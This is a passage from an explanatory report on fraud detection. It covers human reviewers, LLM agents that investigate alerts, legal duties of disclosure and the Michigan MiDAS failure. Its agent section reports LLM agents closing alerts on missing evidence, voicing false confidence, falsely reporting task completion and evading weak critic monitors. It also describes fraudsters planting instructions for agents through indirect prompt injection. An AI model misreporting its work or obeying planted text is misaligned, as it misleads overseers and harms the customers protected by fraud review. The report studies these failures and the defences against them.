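With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1.5$, for example, a combined answer of 30% becomes 66%. The best version, which corrected each person's answers and then the combined answer, cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Correcting only the individual answers raised individuals' miss rate from between 35% and 40% to about 60%. A fraud team would need several analysts per case to use this method, so it could afford to do so only for its most valuable cases.

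### Planting test cases

In the same field experiment, a third of the images were planted cases with known answers, and participants got feedback on those. The share of planted cells that were cancerous was 20% for some participants, as in the real work, and 50% for others. The balanced mix reduced misses on the real images but raised false alarms.

Part of the effect may have come from the prizes, which depended only on the planted images. Participants who saw a balanced mix had good reason to answer as though cancer were common. An employer could create the same incentive, but should first decide whether it wants reviewers to flag more cases. In the merchant's review band, planted cases would reduce the cost of errors only if the miss rate fell by at least 1.5 percentage points for every point the false positive rate rose.

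Planted cases also take time to review. If a third of all cases are planted, a team with 100 real alerts has to review 150. A smaller share might be enough to measure accuracy, though perhaps not to change how analysts judge cases. A team could use closed cases with confirmed outcomes and show some of them with a deliberately wrong score. This would directly test whether analysts catch the machine's mistakes, without putting a customer at risk.

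### Adding a second reviewer

A second opinion helps only if the team combines the opinions sensibly. Majority voting makes a group more accurate than its members when each member is usually right. If each of three people has a chance $p$ of recognising a fraud and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of them recognise it is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p),$$

which is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below 50%. Epping and colleagues saw this happen with the students. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, larger groups missed more of them.

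The merchant's analysts were close to that point. With the score, they caught 49.3% of frauds and declined 12% of honest customers. The table compares four rules on 100 payments of $100 each, using the merchant's costs of $300 for each missed fraud and $80 for each declined honest customer. It leaves out the cost of the analysts' time.

| Rule | Frauds caught | Honest customers declined | Cost of errors |
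|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst decides | 49% | 12% | $3,098 |
| Decline only if both of two analysts would | 24% | 1% | $3,504 |
| Decline if either of two analysts would | 74% | 23% | $2,691 |
| Majority of three | 49% | 4% | $2,567 |

Requiring two people to agree before declining a payment is the most expensive rule here because it lets through three-quarters of the fraud. A majority of three costs the least because it turns away fewer honest customers than one analyst does, although it catches no more fraud. An organisation that mainly wants to stop fraud should decline a payment when either analyst would, or send disagreements to a senior analyst who can contact the customer.

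These figures assume that the analysts decide separately and make unrelated mistakes. The real gains would be smaller, because the rare-target effect makes all analysts prone to the same mistake, and a second reviewer who can see the first decision may just agree with it. Under the majority rule, a third analyst reviews a payment only when the first two disagree, which happens on about a quarter of payments. The rule therefore takes about 125 extra reviews to save $530, so it is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about $4.20.

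## What changes when a language model investigates the alerts?

An analyst who receives a fraud score still has to find out why the payment looks suspicious. A language-model agent can now do much of that work. It can run searches and other software, read the results and choose its next step. For each alert, it gathers records, compares them with the organisation's written procedure, writes a summary, and recommends closing or escalating the alert.

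Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025), in *FIA Framework*, built a group of such agents for card fraud. In their example, a purchase took place 500 miles from the cardholder's home. The investigation runs as follows:

1. A planning agent asks where else the cardholder used the card that week.
2. A coding agent writes a program that retrieves the week's payments and plots them on a map.
3. An agent that can read images finds two clusters, one near the cardholder's home and one near the suspicious purchase.
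4. The planning agent treats the second cluster as unexplained and starts another round of searches.
5. When no further search seems likely to change the assessment, a report-writing agent selects the most important evidence. Another agent then classifies the purchase from that report.

### From a score to an argument

The analysts at the merchant described earlier looked through a payment's details and formed their own view. With an agent, they would receive a few paragraphs that reach a conclusion. They can catch a false statement by opening the record it cites, and poor reasoning by reading carefully. An omission is much harder to catch because nothing in the text points to the missing record. To find it, an analyst may have to repeat the investigation, which uses up the time the agent saved.

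A fluent argument may also worsen automation bias, since even simple explanations often made the merchant's analysts more confident but no more accurate.

### Tests on fraud and money-laundering alerts

Few published studies test whether agents decide fraud alerts correctly, and very few compare agents with human investigators. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 sources on fraud and investigation. None reported calibration, or the time or money spent on each decision. Gabani also says that controlled studies of how these tools affect reviewers are missing.

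Shuster and colleagues report some of the best results. They tested their agents on 500 artificial payments, half of them fraudulent. On one of two datasets, the agents caught 98.4% of the frauds, and 97.6% of the payments they flagged were fraudulent. These figures imply that the agents wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the honest payments. In a queue where one alert in ten is fraud, the same error rates would mean that 82% of the flagged payments were fraudulent.

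In a second test, closer to real use, the agents investigated only 1,500 out of about 500,000 payments, those nearest to a conventional model's cut-off. This raised the share of all frauds caught from 68.0% to 74.3% on one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% on the other.

No fraud expert checked the investigations. Two other language models judged all the evidence relevant, but they rated only what the agents had collected, so their ratings can't show what was missing.

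*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* found that an agent built on the model Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse than a simple cut-off. The agent investigated 60 artificial payments with middling fraud scores, half of them fraudulent, and judged 39 correctly. Calling every payment with a score of at least 0.5 fraudulent would have got 43 right. The agent departed from that rule eight times, always to call a payment legitimate, and was wrong six times, but eight disagreements are too few to rule out chance.

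The agent gave a persuasive explanation for one of its mistakes. It called the fraud score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the receiving account had taken money from nine senders. It then dismissed the payment as legitimate because the payment resembled a past legitimate payment more than a past fraud.

Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested three language models on a related task. Banks compare customers' names with lists of people under sanctions, and nearly all the resulting alerts are false. Huyut created 12,200 artificial customers, screened them to produce 7,383 alerts, and gave the models a written policy for clearing the alerts. A model could close an alert only if the customer's date of birth clearly conflicted with the one on the list or the name was clearly different.

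The models wrongly cleared 1.6% to 2.2% of the sanctioned people whose names had raised an alert. A fixed rule that compared only the dates cleared none, but it sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to a senior investigator, compared with 0.6 to 16.9 for the models. The error rates leave out 21 customers whose dates Huyut's software had generated incorrectly. The models had passed the study's safety test when those customers were included. Huyut suggests having a rule check the dates and a model judge only the names, but has not tested this.

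None of these three studies compared the agents with human investigators. A separate benchmark, *AMLBench* (2026), tests how well agents trace money through 24 real cryptocurrency incidents, not whether they close the right alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports that three analysts in the month-long money-mule trial described earlier said written summaries reduced the effort of sorting alerts, but this does not show that the analysts made fewer mistakes.

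Companies' own claims are mostly about speed. *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%* (Cross, 2026) reports the software company's claim that its agents can resolve up to 95% of alerts. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports the Omaha bank's claim that agents halve the time needed to research alerts. Neither figure is an error rate. A high resolution rate doesn't show that the decisions were correct, because an agent could resolve every alert by closing them all unread.

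### A larger test on security alerts

The most detailed evidence on how these investigations fail comes from computer security, where most alerts are also false and a closed alert may get no further review. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,247 alerts from a recorded network, 225 of them related to an attack. Each agent started with one alert and had to search the network's records for more evidence. The researchers compared five common ways of organising the work, all using GPT-4.1, and then designed a sixth.

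| How the agent worked | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|
| Made a few searches, then decided | 40.4% |
| Used each result to choose the next search | 51.6% |
| Reviewed and revised its own decision | 51.1% |
| Took the majority decision of three investigations | 54.2% |
| Wrote and answered its own checking questions | 70.2% |
| Used a separate investigator, critic and judge | 3.1% |

The agent that made a few searches was right on about 93% of all alerts, even though it missed two-fifths of the attacks.

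Agents often made the mistake of treating an empty search as a sign that nothing had happened, when they may have looked in the wrong place. Across the five common approaches, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those (18%) were attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so these decisions were no better than closing alerts at random.

Self-review also introduced more mistakes than it corrected. The agent that revised its own decisions corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79, and it made most of its changes without any new records. The agent that wrote checking questions corrected 25 and introduced 132.

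The agents also closed alerts on too little evidence. In four of the five approaches, they found fewer useful records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though a closed alert, unlike an escalated one, may never be checked.

The sixth design is meant to fix all three problems. An investigator gathers records and proposes a decision. A critic then challenges the proposal using the same records but without seeing the investigator's reasoning. A judge closes the alert, escalates it or asks for more evidence. The judge may close it only if there is positive evidence of innocence or the search was thorough enough. This design missed seven of the 225 attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, while the other approaches sent 8.5% to 14.0%. It cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds per alert.

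The new design's 3.1% miss rate is less impressive than it looks because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than the new design did. The researchers had also adjusted the design's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same network. On a second network with more varied attacks, the design caught 19 of 20, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

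Results also depended heavily on the language model. In a smaller test of 300 alerts, the same design caught 93% of attack alerts with Qwen3.5 9B and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. A fraud team should therefore not expect a 3.1% miss rate, but it should check its own agents for the same three failures.

### Which signals reveal a bad investigation?

The agent's stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect. In one example from Tsegai and colleagues, the agent stated 95% confidence in a false claim that a series of ordinary email logins was an attack. One example doesn't show how often this happens, so before relying on stated confidence, a bank would have to compare it with the outcomes of its own alerts.

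There is also evidence that models often answer when they should admit ignorance. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that when the models did not know an answer, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. The test covers factual recall across many topics, so an agent reading bank records could guess much less or much more often. The rate can also change sharply between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, so a bank should repeat its own tests whenever it changes models.

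Giving an agent the option to escalate does not ensure that it will. The agent in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* could escalate any of the 60 cases but never did, although it got 21 wrong.

Agreement across repeated runs is a more independent signal, but taking the majority decision can discard useful information. In the security test, the majority of three investigations missed more attacks than one brief investigation did. Disagreement was more useful, because at least one of the five common approaches escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), while the best single approach escalated only 60%. If every alert escalated by at least one approach had gone to a person, that person would have reviewed 342 alerts, or 27% of the total. Repeating one approach five times would probably produce less disagreement, because the runs are more likely to make the same searches.

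A missing-evidence check doesn't depend on the model's judgment of its own work, because an ordinary program can block an agent from closing an alert if none of its searches found any records. Across the five approaches, this check would have sent people 211 of the 602 missed attacks, but also 937 harmless alerts.

A similar program can check whether the decision follows from the findings. One of Huyut's models wrongly cleared 24 sanctioned people. In 17 of those cases, it had judged the name and date compatible with the list, so under the policy it should have escalated. The program would have caught all 17 by comparing the recorded findings with the decision, with almost no computation.

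A second model acting as critic has a mixed record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that wrongly reported finishing a task. People who reviewed the 10% of cases that the best model critic ranked as most suspicious found 13% of the false reports, compared with about 10% if they had chosen cases at random. A simple statistical model trained to recognise such failures found 72% of them, although half the cases it flagged were false alarms.

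The critic and judge in the security test did better, but only at removing false alarms. They reversed 31 of the investigator's decisions, and each reversal correctly closed a harmless alert. They never reversed a decision to close an alert that was a real attack. The system made 19 final mistakes, and the critic had rated its objection to each of them at 0.2 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. A weak objection from a critic is therefore poor evidence that an alert is safe to close.

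### A summary without the decisive record

Suppose a bank's software raises an alert when a customer sends $8,000 to a new payee. The bank's procedure requires four checks.

| Required check | What the agent searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in the past 12 months | 12 months | $7,500 to a builder in March |
| Account changes in the past 30 days | 7 days | None found |
| Device used for the payment | This payment | A registered phone |
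| Fraud reports about the payee | All dates | None found |

The agent writes that the customer has paid for building work before, used a registered phone and made no recent changes to the account. It proposes closing the alert and gives its confidence as 95%. But nine days before the payment, a thief had reset the password and registered that phone.

The summary would pass most checks. Its stated confidence is high, and the decision follows from the findings. A critic that compares the summary with the retrieved records would find support for every statement. Five repeated runs would agree if they all searched seven days. If one run searched 30 days, its disagreement would be a warning, but a majority vote would discard it.

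A missing-evidence check would catch the error. A program would compare the seven days in the search log with the 30 days the procedure requires and block the closure. A full 30-day search would then find the password reset, and the alert would go to an analyst, who would call the customer on the phone number the bank had before the reset.

This check works only for records that the procedure names. If the only clue were a note elsewhere that the customer's daughter had called the bank, worried about a stranger, a person might find it by investigating from the original alert without reading the summary first. Random audits of closed alerts should work this way, because an auditor who starts from the summary may miss what it left out. Even separate agents can miss the same evidence. On the second network, the investigator used a search term so narrow that it found only the original alert,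 and the critic and judge both accepted that incomplete evidence.

### Text planted by a fraudster

Fraudsters write some of the text that an agent reads, such as payment references, invoices and letters disputing a charge. They could always lie in these documents, but now they can also include instructions for the agent, an attack called indirect prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives both the bank's instructions and the fraudster's document as text and does not reliably separate them.

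Gabani cites a large public competition in which all 13 leading models were vulnerable to attack, with 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeding. A fraudster can keep trying, and if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts at the 0.5% rate and 59% after ten attempts at the 8.5% rate. These figures come from a general test, and Gabani found no study that tested a complete fraud-review system against several kinds of attack.

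An analyst who reads only the summary may never see the planted text. The safest response is to limit what the agent can do. An agent that reads outside documents could propose a decision but not carry it out, and the bank could accept a claim that supports closing the alert only if its own records confirm it. The bank could also run the investigation again without the customer's documents. If the proposal changes from "close" to "escalate", a person should read those documents. Honest customers' documents will sometimes change the result too, so this would add to the review load.

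### Closing alerts without a person

The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, comes closest to a rule on this question. As Huyut explains, it allows automated decisions about starting, refusing or continuing a business relationship, or about how closely to check a customer, only if they are "subject to meaningful human intervention". Customers can also ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. It is unclear whether closing an alert counts as such a decision. In the United States, banks don't have to document a decision not to file a report, so an alert that an agent closes could leave little trace unless the bank chooses to keep the search log.

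Public descriptions of these tools often leave the final decision to people or omit who makes it. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that draft suspicious activity reports for human investigators to review and refine. FNBO's claim is about time spent on research, not who closes the alert.

People who review only the alerts the agent escalates won't find the crimes it missed, because those are among the alerts it closed. Huyut therefore recommends that people check a sample of the closed alerts. In the security test, though, the best design closed 1,017 alerts, only seven of which were attacks, so a reviewer choosing at random would have to open about 145 to find one. A bank can find some mistakes sooner by first checking closed alerts where the agent's search was incomplete or its conclusion differed between runs, but it still needs random checks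 to find mistakes that show neither warning sign.

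## What must be disclosed about the system's limits, and to whom?

A team that carefully tests its fraud system learns which frauds the system misses, which honest customers it tends to flag, and how old the evidence is. This knowledge is useful only to people who can act on it. Analysts, managers, auditors and the people the system blocks need different facts because they make different decisions.

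An analyst decides one case at a time, so they need to know how often similar scores have turned out to be fraud and what the model could not take into account. An overall accuracy figure would not change what they do. If a model scores each account application separately, for example, an analyst who isn't told this may assume the software has already checked whether the same phone number appears on other applications, and so not check it themselves.

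The manager who authorises automatic decisions needs the rates of missed fraud and false positives, broken down by type of customer and application. The manager also needs to know when the team collected the evidence and how fast the team assumes fraud can change. A plan to send unusual cases to people has to include the number of people available to review them.

Supervisors and auditors need the raw outcomes, the tests that went badly, and a record of who changed the thresholds and when, so that they can decide whether to trust the manager's figures. A summary isn't enough because its author chose what to include. At U.S. Bank, an auditor who received only the investigated alerts would have had little sign of the suspicious activity below the threshold.

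Someone whose application has been refused can correct a mistake, appeal or go elsewhere. To choose, they need to know which facts they can correct, who can change the decision and how long that will take. They also need to know that software was involved, or they won't think to question it.

### A one-page statement of limits

The following statement is for an invented bank's account-opening model. It is the internal version, for managers and auditors.

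| Item | Statement, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Ranks online applications for personal accounts by risk of identity fraud. Staff must not use the score to judge whether someone can repay credit or to look for money laundering. |
| Evidence | 120,000 applications from January to March 2026. Investigators checked the identity of every flagged applicant without seeing the score. The bank followed all other applicants' accounts for six months. |
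| Date of last evidence | Full outcomes cover applications up to March 2026. In October, random audits found 2 frauds among 300 automatic approvals. The true rate could be as high as about 2%, so the audits can't show whether the model has got worse since March. |
| Known blind spots | Groups of linked applications. Thieves who have all of a real person's correct details. Honest customers who later sell their accounts to criminals. Refugee travel documents, which appeared in fewer than 200 training cases. |
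| A person must decide | Every rejection. Any credit line requested through the mobile app. Any application with an identity document that was rare in training. Every application, if the latest full outcomes are more than 12 months old. |
| Responsible manager | Head of account-opening fraud, who can stop automatic approvals the same day. |

The statement also gives error rates for each group.

| Applications | Frauds caught | Honest applicants flagged | Share of alerts that were fraud |
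|---|---|---|---|
| All | 660 of 1,320 (50%) | 5,929 of 118,680 (5.0%) | 10.0% |
| Applicant under 50 | 450 of 900 (50%) | 3,119 of 89,100 (3.5%) | 12.6% |
| Applicant 50 or over | 210 of 420 (50%) | 2,810 of 29,580 (9.5%) | 7.0% |
| Through the website | 576 of 1,020 (56%) | 5,141 of 98,980 (5.2%) | 10.1% |
| Through the mobile app | 84 of 300 (28%) | 788 of 19,700 (4.0%) | 9.6% |

Suppose the bank tolerates up to 1% fraud among automatic approvals. The model is within that limit overall, with 660 frauds among 113,411 unflagged applications (0.58%), but on the mobile app it missed 216 frauds among 19,128 (1.13%). A manager who saw only the overall rate would let the system keep approving mobile applications automatically. Analysts would not notice the problem either, because about one alert in ten is fraud in both channels. The bank therefore has a person approve credit lines on the app,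 where a thief could do the most damage.

The age figures matter to applicants. The model is almost three times as likely to flag an honest applicant aged 50 or over as a younger honest one, and 93% of the older applicants it flags are honest. Analysts therefore have good reason not to treat a flag as an accusation.

### Which fraud systems does the EU AI Act cover?

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires a similar statement, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the supplier must provide instructions to the organisation using the system. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

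Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and must be made aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not mention time, though "support" could reasonably include more staff when the caseload is heavy. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses such a system to help make decisions about them.

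The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and assessing whether people are creditworthy, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these categories, and the law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* covers insurance.

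| Purpose of the system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Flagging benefit claims for possible fraud | Yes, even if a caseworker makes the decision |
| Detecting forged documents in loan applications | No |
| Assessing whether applicants will repay a loan | Yes |
| Detecting money laundering | No, unless it is also meant to assess creditworthiness |
| Pricing life or health insurance, with some fraud detection | Yes, unless the fraud detection is a separate system |

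The Commission counts the flagging of benefit claims as high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The exception for financial fraud applies only if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose, although a lender may still use the output to assess credit. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

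The invented bank's model would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules as long as staff follow the statement and don't use the model to judge creditworthiness. An applicant whom it wrongly flags would have fewer rights under the Act than a wrongly flagged benefit claimant. Claimants are often poorer, which is a reason to protect them more, but a bank can adopt the same safeguards voluntarily.

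Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Fraud teams retrain their models often, so they will have to work out which changes count as significant. Detailed technical standards are also late. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated), only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

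Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when a person made the decision, so it could help a claimant whose caseworker refused a benefit after the system flagged the claim for fraud.

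It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right today. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX of the Act, which contains it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them for Annex III don't apply until December 2027. An organisation could also rely on the exemption for existing systems. According to a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the right is likely to have limited practical effect because EU data protection law already provides a similar one.

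### Automated decisions under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers banks and merchants. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a bank account would probably qualify, while declining one online purchase might not. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. The GDPR's introductory text lists fraud prevention as one purpose for which a law might authorise them. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

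An organisation that produces a score may be subject to Article 22 even if someone else acts on the score. In case C-634/21 (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning would probably apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks that reject nearly everyone above a cut-off. The ruling also suggests that a bank gains little legal protection from an analyst who approves whatever the model recommends.

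Case C-203/22 (2025) arose when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be one acceptable approach.

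If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The GDPR also lets national laws restrict people's rights where necessary to prevent or investigate crime, so a suspected fraudster will not always get the same explanation as someone refused a phone contract.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make it easier for a bank to justify automatic rejections, though the right to human intervention would remain.

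Britain has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Companies can now make significant automated decisions in more circumstances, but they must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. A decision counts as automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and organisations must consider how far it depends on profiling when they judge this.

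The Act created a simpler legal basis for using personal data to prevent crime, but an organisation that relies on that basis cannot make significant decisions by software alone. A bank that wants to reject applicants automatically needs a different legal basis, which may require it to weigh its own interests against the applicants' interests.

Staff at Britain's benefits department make all the payment decisions on Universal Credit advances, so the new articles may not cover the department's model. A claimant could still argue that the model's referral is itself a significant automated decision if it delays money needed for food or rent.

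### Explaining a decision without revealing a report

In money-laundering cases, the law requires banks to explain some decisions and keep others secret. Article 76 of the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation 2024/1624, will limit automated decisions to data the bank obtained through its required customer checks, in addition to requiring the human intervention described earlier. A bank that buys extra data about people's online behaviour would therefore have to show that the data is part of those checks.

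The customer's right to an explanation and a challenge does not extend to a report of suspicious activity. Article 73 forbids the bank from telling customers that it has filed a report, or that it is or may be carrying out a money-laundering analysis. Telling them, known as tipping off, could give a criminal time to move the money or destroy evidence. The United States and Britain have similar bans.

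A customer may notice that a payment is delayed anyway. Under the EU regulation, a bank must generally hold a suspicious transaction until it has filed a report. If the authorities have not told it otherwise within three working days, it may go ahead after assessing the risks. During that time, the bank can't tell the customer why the payment has not arrived.

Giving no reason can also tip someone off. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants a month and reports 20 of them. If it gives reasons to everyone except those 20, they can guess that they have been reported. Sending everyone the same vague letter would avoid this, but the other 980 would get less help than they could have had. The bank would do better to give any reason that is true whether or not it has filed a report, such as an address it could not verify. Everyone with an unverified address would get that reason, including those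 the bank has reported. Some cases will have no such reason, so the bank also needs a standard letter that it sends often enough not to arouse suspicion.

The regulation also allows banks in an information-sharing partnership to share AI-generated findings only if the process had adequate human oversight. Without that oversight, a mistaken flag on an honest customer could spread from one bank to another.

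### US guidance for banks

From 2011 until 17 April 2026, the main US guidance on model risk was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) then replaced it, and two other banking regulators issued the same text. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models.

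The new guidance recommends that users of a model understand its limits and that banks monitor its performance. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before testing is complete, it should tell the relevant people about the model's limits and consider restricting its use. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by independent experts with enough influence to get changes made. Banks should apply the same principles to models they buy, even if the supplier won't share the code or data.

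These recommendations fit the statement of limits well, but the guidance sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It gives customers no right to an explanation.

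The guidance also leaves out much of a modern fraud system. Suppose a random forest scores a payment, a fixed rule sends it for review because the amount exceeds $5,000, and a language-model agent investigates. The guidance covers the random forest but excludes simple fixed rules. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as new and rapidly changing. They still expect each bank to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools. A bank that wants to know why the payment went through should keep one statement of limits for the whole process, since any of the three parts could have caused the mistake.

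### How much can an organisation reveal to the public?

The main argument for secrecy is that fraudsters read the notices too. If the invented bank announced that it had too little evidence to trust its model on the mobile app, thieves would use the app. The kind of explanation suggested in C-203/22 carries a similar risk. Telling an applicant "we would have accepted you if you had lived at your address for two years" helps an honest person understand the decision, but it also tells a thief what to write on the next application.

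Keeping the rules secret gives limited protection against organised fraud. A gang can learn them by submitting 50 applications with small variations and seeing which succeed, whereas an honest person usually applies once and is left confused. But each attempt uses up a stolen identity and may give the bank evidence about the gang, so secrecy still makes fraud slower and more expensive.

A sensible compromise is for the bank to publish the error rates that affect honest people and keep confidential those that thieves could exploit. It could publish its false positive rates of 3.5% for applicants under 50 and 9.5% for older ones. These would be of little use to a thief with one stolen identity, who can't easily change the date of birth, although a gang with many identities might favour younger ones. The bank should disclose the share of fraud caught on the app (28%) only to managers, auditors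 and regulators, at least until it has fixed the problem.

Britain's benefits department disclosed an error of this kind when it reported that its model performed worse for claimants aged 35 and over. Claimants and campaigners can cite the finding as a reason to question the system, and it doesn't show anyone how to make a false claim look genuine.

Organisations can describe their appeal routes in full. A bank's notice to a refused applicant might read: "We could not confirm your identity. Software helped us make this decision. You can bring your passport to a branch within 30 days, and a member of staff who was not involved will decide again." This notice reveals no score or cut-off, and it asks for something an honest person can usually provide more easily than a thief, so the appeal produces new evidence. The bank should offer people who have no passport or cannot travel another way to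 confirm their identity.

Offering an appeal does not justify withholding all other information. A customer who doesn't know which fact was wrong may submit the wrong document, and some honest people will give up. Customers also cannot check whether a bank's claims about its error rates are true. An independent auditor or regulator can examine the confidential details on their behalf, much as a court examines a disputed trade secret under C-203/22.

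### Alerts and reviews as evidence

Records made for analysts and auditors can also be used in court. Gilfix and Gicqueau, in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, argue that documented alerts and review decisions may affect lawsuits over the financial exploitation of older people. The records can help show what a bank knew before it released a suspicious payment.

Suppose a model flags a $40,000 transfer by an 82-year-old customer, and an analyst releases it 30 seconds later with the note "looks fine". If the customer was being scammed, the family's lawyer can use the alert to argue that the bank ignored a warning. If the analyst had instead called the customer on a number already on file, asked who requested the money and written down the answers, the record could help the bank defend itself, even though the money was lost.

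This might tempt a bank to keep fewer records or avoid tests that could reveal problems. In the U.S. Bank case, the authorities used the results of the bank's below-threshold tests as evidence, but they also relied on its decision to stop testing. A bank without records also has a harder time showing that a mistaken decision was reasonable.

A useful record preserves what the analyst saw when making the decision, because the model and its cut-offs may have changed by the time a case reaches court. It should include the score, the model version, any written summary, the checks the analyst made and the reason for the decision. If a language-model agent investigated first, the bank should also keep the agent's search log, which may show that the agent never looked at the decisive evidence.

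Article 77 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will require banks to record how they assessed possible suspicious activity, including the information they considered, even if they decide not to file a report. They will generally have to keep the record for five years after the business relationship or one-off transaction ends. US banks have no such duty when they decide not to file. US law keeps suspicious activity reports confidential in private lawsuits, although the underlying transaction records can be used as evidence.

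The AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months. An appeal over a benefit could easily last longer, so a public authority should keep the logs until the claimant can no longer challenge the decision.

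## What should happen when a system is found to be failing?

In several well-documented failures, people knew a fraud system was wrong long before anyone stopped it. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, made fraud decisions automatically for 22 months and later reversed most of them.

### How Michigan's system inferred fraud

The agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) puts its cost at $47 million and notes that a state report described it as designed to operate without human intervention. MiDAS was not a statistical model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, it followed fixed "logic trees" supplied by the agency:

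1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits people had claimed. If they didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. If they didn't answer in time, MiDAS recorded that they had deliberately deceived the agency.
3. If they did answer, certain multiple-choice options led to the same finding, even for people who indicated that they had not given false information on purpose.
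4. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If they didn't pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Nothing in the program could determine whether someone had meant to deceive the agency, although that is what separates fraud from a mistake.

The wage comparison was also unreliable, because the agency often spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging gives $500 a week for the whole quarter, so an honest claimant appears to have hidden eight weeks of earnings.

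Many people never saw the accusation. Teddy Broe, one of the claimants in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account Broe had stopped using when the benefits ended. Another claimant, Grant Bauserman, protested a demand for $19,910 in time. The agency took Bauserman's tax refund anyway, then declared its finding void three months later and returned the money.

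Staff could carry out every stage except generating the questionnaire, but they applied the same logic trees as MiDAS, so a staff member's name on a decision did not show that anyone had investigated. A consulting company, CSG, had advised the agency to let MiDAS recommend decisions and have examiners review them. Under this plan, an examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval, which might have discouraged corrections. CSG also recommended averaging wages when better information was missing, and urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud.

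### How many findings were wrong?

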